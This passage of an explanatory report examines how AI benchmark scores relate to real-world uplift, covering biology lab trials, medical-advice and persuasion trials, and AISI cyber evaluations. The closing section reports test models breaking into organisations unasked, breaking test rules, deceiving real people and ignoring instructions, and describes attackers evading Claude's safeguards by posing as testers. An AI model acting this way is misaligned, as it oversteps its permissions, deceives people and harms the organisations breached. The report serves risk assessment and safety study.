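The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. Some answers were hard to make sense of. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of performance.

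Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware one. For the others, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, and a human expert then looked for implausible values. When the researchers tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human estimates, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. With all the factors combined, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

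Moderate differences can grow this much because the factors multiply. If an attack has five steps, an expert who gives each step a 50% chance of success will estimate about a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. An expert who gives each step 60% will estimate about 8%. Any disagreement about the number of attackers or the damage multiplies the difference again.

The benchmark scores are measurements, and the researchers based their estimates of risk without AI partly on records of past attacks, but the link between the two is a matter of judgement. In some cases that link is quite distant. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers deceive people into giving them access, so they relied on scores from technical tasks. The method is still useful for finding exactly where experts disagree, as the split between Groups A and B shows. To resolve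 such disagreements, the pilot study recommends measuring the link directly in uplift trials.

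## Trials of whether models help novices in biology

Researchers have evaluated the same generation of models with both a well-known written biology test and a large trial of whether models help novices in the laboratory. The test results suggested that the models could give expert-level help, but the trial found no clear benefit.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Each question describes a problem with a virology experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer counts as right only if the test-taker picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

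Virologists averaged about 22%, although they could use any resources except language models and colleagues. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The developers used only the questions without images, which excluded 172 of the 279 questions. Even the full test doesn't require anyone to obtain materials, handle equipment, or notice and recover from their own mistakes.

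Scores like these influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra protections in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. Those companies could no longer argue that their models were incapable of giving such help.

### The same questions, answered by novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices the VCT and seven other sets of tasks, all done on paper or a computer. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most of them did one task, either with or without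 models.

Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT without models and 27.7% with them, exceeding the experts' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. A novice can therefore score much higher on a written test by copying the model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

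Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task, where novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others. Still, it suggests that measured uplift depends heavily on what information the comparison group already has.

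The written results come from only ten people, who knew which condition they were in. Some participants in the study had experience testing or prompting models, so they may have got more help from the models than most novices would.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It took place at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

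An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models partly for their VCT scores, and used versions without the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Before being assigned to a group, all participants had four hours of training in using language models.

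Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

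The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models managed this, compared with five without. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded. For four of the individual tasks, the percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
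| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Core: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Preliminary: measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Additional: measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. That comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

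People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached each of 21 steps. A determined person with more than eight weeks might go on to finish a task, but the trial can't show how often that would happen.

The participants' conversations with the models help explain the results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The group with models requested materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would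 have helped.

### What nine successes can show

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, far more than did. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference (90% power).

In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Their predictions were too high for both groups. Comparing them with the trial results is a useful check on the practice of asking experts what a model's abilities mean for real tasks.

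So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. On average, nine or ten people with models would then have succeeded, compared with five without. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

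After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% would complete it with language models, with an interval from 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that language models help at all is 85.5%.

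The trial therefore neither proves uplift nor rules it out, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users. It offers some reassurance about a fivefold increase but none about a doubling. The combined estimate is less reliable than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after they knew how few people had succeeded, and because it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

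### Trials of planning

Earlier trials mostly tested whether people could research or plan an attack on paper. The table is based on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues. The last column gives the uplift ratio, which is 1 if the model makes no difference.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, a research organisation, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94, not significant |
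| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Research questions about creating a biological threat | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Draft a plan to acquire biological weapons | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Draft a plan to acquire biological weapons | 2.5, significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Not given | Reconstruct a virus | 1.97, significance not given |

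The two trials from 2024 used much older models, so they are mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's later results are higher, and the result for Opus 4 contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. But the ratios aren't precise enough to rank models across trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in the trial listed above but only 1.5 in the Opus 4 trial, where the difference was not statistically significant.

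Comparisons within one trial are more informative. In the virus task, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. This suggests that models helped more with such tasks as they improved, but without knowing the number of participants, we can't tell how much of the increase is due to chance.

Other developer trials found no significant effect. One, by Anthropic, had only eight people in each condition. In another, Meta tested for uplift in planning chemical or biological attacks but didn't give the number of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the existing trials as a group for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

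### Why the answers differ

With much the same models, novices' scores on the VCT rose more than fivefold, but their completion rate in the laboratory didn't rise. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and covered different parts of biology, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

One explanation is that written tests and planning trials assess only text, and a plan that earns twice the marks isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. In the laboratory, participants had to act on the advice, and a single error could ruin days of work. To succeed at assembling DNA, for example, they had to make two products that both matched their targets exactly.

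Novices also have to ask their own questions, whereas experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and included the details needed to answer them. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that matters. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Neither trial can settle this, because both recruited novices.

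The most disputed explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and can't easily learn from text. The high ratings for YouTube support this explanation, since videos show people what to do with their hands. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

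*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this warning. More than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for them because people usually learn it from a mentor.

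This dispute affects what we should expect from better models. If poor advice held the novices back, more accurate models should help them more, but if the main obstacle was manual skill, a model's higher score on a written test may make little difference.

### What a sound trial needs

Besides comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers:

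- check that results on the safe stand-in task predict results on similar tasks before they draw conclusions about a dangerous one;
- recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, for example a fivefold increase;
- follow up a result of "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance;
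- register their plans before collecting data, in a secure registry if the details are sensitive;
- vary the conditions that could increase uplift, such as training in how to use the model, extra software, and time to learn.

Hong and colleagues met several of these standards. They registered the trial in advance, gave participants weeks to learn, and recruited enough people to detect a fivefold increase, which would take only about 50 per group at the low success rate they found. They didn't report an equivalence test. They also didn't validate the separate tasks against a complete project, and they left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their results don't measure how likely a novice is to complete a real project alone.

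Some features of the trial, such as the missing safety classifiers, would make models look more useful than they are to the public. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had no software built to connect the models to laboratory work, which would make the models look less useful than they could be to an attacker.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using trials to find out which benchmarks predict uplift. Researchers would fit an equation of this form:

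predicted uplift = (β₁ × score on benchmark 1) + (β₂ × score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that benchmark score rises by one point. If the equation predicted the results of new trials well, developers would need to run a trial only when the prediction passed a threshold. Accurate predictions would also be direct evidence that the benchmarks predict uplift, though not yet that they predict harm. Researchers don't have the data to fit the equation properly, because there are only a few trials and most used different tasks and scoring. They would need to repeat the same trial with several models of different ability.

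### Newer models

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, because models, supporting tools and people's skill in using them will all improve. VCT scores have risen since mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the problems that participants failed to solve. For instance, a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

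This is good evidence that one cause of failure has become weaker, but the test evaluated advice, not people using it. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The delay is partly unavoidable. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

Developers therefore have to decide on safeguards using current benchmark scores and trials of older models. The rise in VCT scores is a good reason to repeat the laboratory trial and to keep precautionary safeguards in place until the results are available. But developers can't use the rise to estimate how many more novices would succeed, because the only large trial found no clear link between good answers and finished laboratory work.

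## Trials with ordinary users on health advice and persuasion

We might expect written tests to predict results better for health advice than for the laboratory trial. The novices in that trial also needed manual skill, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache mainly needs information. People ask ChatGPT more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

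### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial of whether chatbots help people judge medical problems. It appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Andrew Bean, of the University of Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario gave the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including some irrelevant details. The doctors unanimously chose the best course of action from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

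The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined they were the patient in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

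| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

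Chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. In the paper's abstract, this result appears only as chatbot users doing no better than the control group on either task, which is true but understates it. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that at most about 48% of that group succeeded. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses on that task were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

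Conversation with users explains only part of the poor results on choosing a course of action. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the correct course in only 56% of cases on average.

### Where the information was lost

The models were less accurate partly because participants often didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

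The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, another model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most serious example, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the other participant how quickly the headache started.

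The second loss came after the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

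A small study suggests that laypeople have trouble judging medical answers more generally. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT best on accuracy and lowest on potential harm, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. If that holds for larger groups, a developer can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that its model's medical advice is safe.

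### Did exam scores predict the results?

Bean and colleagues then tested whether a standard benchmark would have predicted these failures. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on a topic with how well people using that model had done on the matching scenario.

The models usually reached 60%, the approximate pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases, fewer than 20% of a model's users got a scenario right even though the model scored above 80% on the matching topic.

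The test has some weaknesses. The researchers added it after registering their plans for the trial, and some of the topic scores are very imprecise. They found only six questions related to tinnitus, for example, so a single question moves that score by 17 percentage points. Such random error makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The test also mainly compares topics, and with only three models, the trial can't establish whether a model that scores higher overall is more useful to patients. It does show that a model can pass the exam questions and still get poor results with users.

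### Simulated users as a substitute for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many developers and researchers test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told it to use everyday language, invent no symptoms, and get help from the chatbot before answering the two questions.

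The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than the real participants. They also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

The researchers fitted a line relating the two sets of results to see whether the simulations could at least identify the harder scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did too, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated results did not help predict the real ones. The slopes for the course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. Those for naming conditions were between -0.17 and -0.01, effectively zero.

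Researchers have since tried to make simulated patients more realistic. *VeriSim* (2026) makes them communicate less clearly, as real patients often do. This lowered the score of a large medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, from 79.2 to 63.1, and that of the much smaller BioMistral-7B from 64.2 to 41.8. The drop suggests that tests with articulate simulated patients overstate how well the models perform. Nobody compared the lower scores with the results of real patients using the same models, so it's unclear whether those scores are accurate.

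Most checks of simulators don't test whether simulated users behave in particular ways as often as real people do. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark based on records from general practice, two senior physicians reviewed 32 simulated consultations and judged the patients' lines plausible and consistent with the records. A simulated patient can pass this check and still leave out symptoms or ignore good advice more or less often than real patients do. Researchers who have compared simulators with people have found differences. *PSI-Bench* (2026), for example, reports that simulated patients with depression differ from human ones.

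Some tests rule out certain human reactions by design. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examines the simulated user in τ-bench, a popular test of agents that use tools. This user ends the conversation only when its goal is met, so it can't change its mind or give up. A test with such a user can't detect whether a product drives people away or talks them into something they would otherwise refuse.

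### Objections to the trial, and newer models

One expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison between models alone and models with users "somewhat misleading", because people with experience of language models probably wrote the queries for the models alone. This is a fair criticism of the 95% figure, which shows what a model can do with a complete and well-organised description. The criticism doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, which matters more for patients.

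Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may talk differently about made-up scenarios than about their own health. It is unclear whether such scenarios make chatbots look more or less helpful than they are to real patients. Real patients can feel their symptoms and have more reason to be thorough, but they may also be frightened or in pain, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out fear and pain.

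A more serious objection is the age of the models, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. OpenAI, citing internal data, told CNA that its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial. One of the trial's co-authors replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

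The published evidence on newer models is mixed, and it comes from tests without users:

- Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models weren't more accurate overall, although reasoning models got better at recognising cases that needed only self-care.
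- A study of 21 models, including GPT-5, found that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. But when the models had only limited information about a patient, they were wrong about 80% of the time, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*.
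- GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency or made major safety errors.

The second result is the most relevant to the Oxford trial, because participants there often gave the models incomplete information. A model that needs a full case history to perform well could score higher on exams every year and still fail the same users. It could also improve a great deal if its developer trained it to ask the questions a doctor would ask.

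Only another trial with people can settle this. A registered trial listed by Syfrah randomly assigns laypeople to DeepSeek or a search engine and asks them to diagnose common illnesses, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

### Persuasion and the size of the model

Persuasion trials can measure their main outcome directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

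Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points to a model's effect. The increase was 1.8 points among models that the researchers had given identical further training. The largest of these was trained with about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a gap of nearly 7 points on that trend.

Among the companies' own finished models, however, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. GPT-4o's March 2025 version shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. In a direct comparison, it also shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version. The two versions were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. By the study's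 estimate, a developer would need more than 100 times the computation to get the same gain from size alone.

Post-training aimed at persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive. The most successful method trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models.

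Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than simply to be persuasive, also raised its effect by 27%, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

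These results weaken the inability argument for persuasion. A developer can't assume that a small model will be unpersuasive, since someone else may be able to retrain it. But the study measured size, not benchmark scores, which post-training can also raise. The newer GPT-4o's advantage may therefore partly reflect greater general capability.

### Debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with debaters, including four world champions, who had strong incentives to perform well. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

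| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

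The AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters once the researchers held it to similar message lengths and delays. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. Under the restrictions, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The limits on length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, though a limit on message length would not change a model's score on an exam benchmark.

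In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

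Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

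### What trials add and what they leave out

The Oxford trial found a failure that high scores did not reveal. In the persuasion trials, the models' ability to persuade depended heavily on tuning, instructions and product design. The user's role may explain part of the difference. Someone seeking health advice has to work out which facts matter and which suggestion to trust, whereas a model used for persuasion starts with a goal and can write most of the conversation. In both cases, people were poor judges of what they read. Participants in the 2026 persuasion study were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false.

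Random assignment let the researchers measure the effect of using the models. MedQA has no control group, so it could not have shown that people named more relevant conditions without a chatbot. But the right comparison changes over time. AI summaries in search results were still uncommon when the Oxford team collected its data, and a control group searching the web today would probably see many more of them.

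None of these trials measured harm. A wrong answer about a hypothetical headache doesn't injure anyone, and giving to Save the Children is a good outcome. A change of opinion isn't harmful in itself and may leave someone better informed. Results for one outcome also may not hold for another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated.

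The trials also don't measure how often the situations they create arise in everyday life. To estimate that, we would need to know how many of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health questions come from people with an emergency, and how many voters would argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median in the opinion experiments, if nobody paid them. Participants spoke to the persuasive models only a few times, so we don't know the effect of talking to one every day.

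The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026). If these studies include enough models, researchers could finally test whether models with higher medical scores help patients more.

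## Cyber tests and the intrusions of 2026

Those trials didn't measure harm, but test scores can be compared with harm more directly in hacking, because AI systems have broken into real computer networks and evaluators had already published scores for similar models. The scores were a good indication of what models could do, but a much weaker indication that several intrusions would happen during testing, when nobody had asked the model to attack the victim.

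### From questions to simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has made its tests more realistic as models have improved.

It began by questioning models in a chat. Like the cyber questions in WMDP, this tests what a model knows about attacks, not whether it can carry one out.

AISI then added capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI grades the challenges by the experience a person would need, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. Success on apprentice challenges rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release.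 A model also completed an expert challenge for the first time in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing expert challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but an intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days. To test whether models can do that, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, The Last Ones, reproduces a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

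In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise, since the 95% intervals are roughly 26–88% for the later version and 7–65% for the earlier one. The later version also finished a second range, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence of progress.

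AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. The faster rate would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year, instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest challenges, so the tests could no longer measure their limits.

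GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

The ranges AISI used in the spring had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

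AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

A configuration error had made the range easier by giving the models access to internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was responding to the attack, and that the network had no cloud services, which most organisations use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in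 AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Other evaluators test models on real products. FrontierCyber, a set of tests from the security company Irregular, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra improved substantially on the three easier levels but solved nothing at the hardest.

### The intrusions

The table compares six cases with the test results available at about the time of each.

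| When | System | Known harm | Relevant test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Code, directed by people | Intruders entered a few of about 30 target organisations | Models completed about half of apprentice challenges |
| Disclosed July 2026 | Claude models under test | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step range |
| 8–13 July 2026 | An internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, under test | Access to Hugging Face's systems, credentials and private code | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step range |
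| 25–28 July 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5, under test at AISI | Deception of real people, but no lasting harm found | As above, plus AISI's finding that models break test rules |
| Confirmed September 2026 | An OpenAI agent | Access to non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | No direct match, because the model is unidentified |
| November 2026 | Unidentified AI tools | British benefits services offline for days | No direct match, because the model is unidentified |

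Anthropic reported the first case in November 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic said Claude did most of the work, but people chose the targets. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be a security firm doing authorised tests.

Scores from that period could have made the risk look smaller than it was. AISI later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as the attacks, had an 80% success rate only on challenges that take a human expert no more than about 16 minutes. But attackers can divide a long operation into short tasks, retry the ones that fail and step in when the model gets stuck, so a model can do more with a skilled person directing it than its score from working alone suggests.

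In the second case, Anthropic gave its models hacking tasks in an outside company's testing environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

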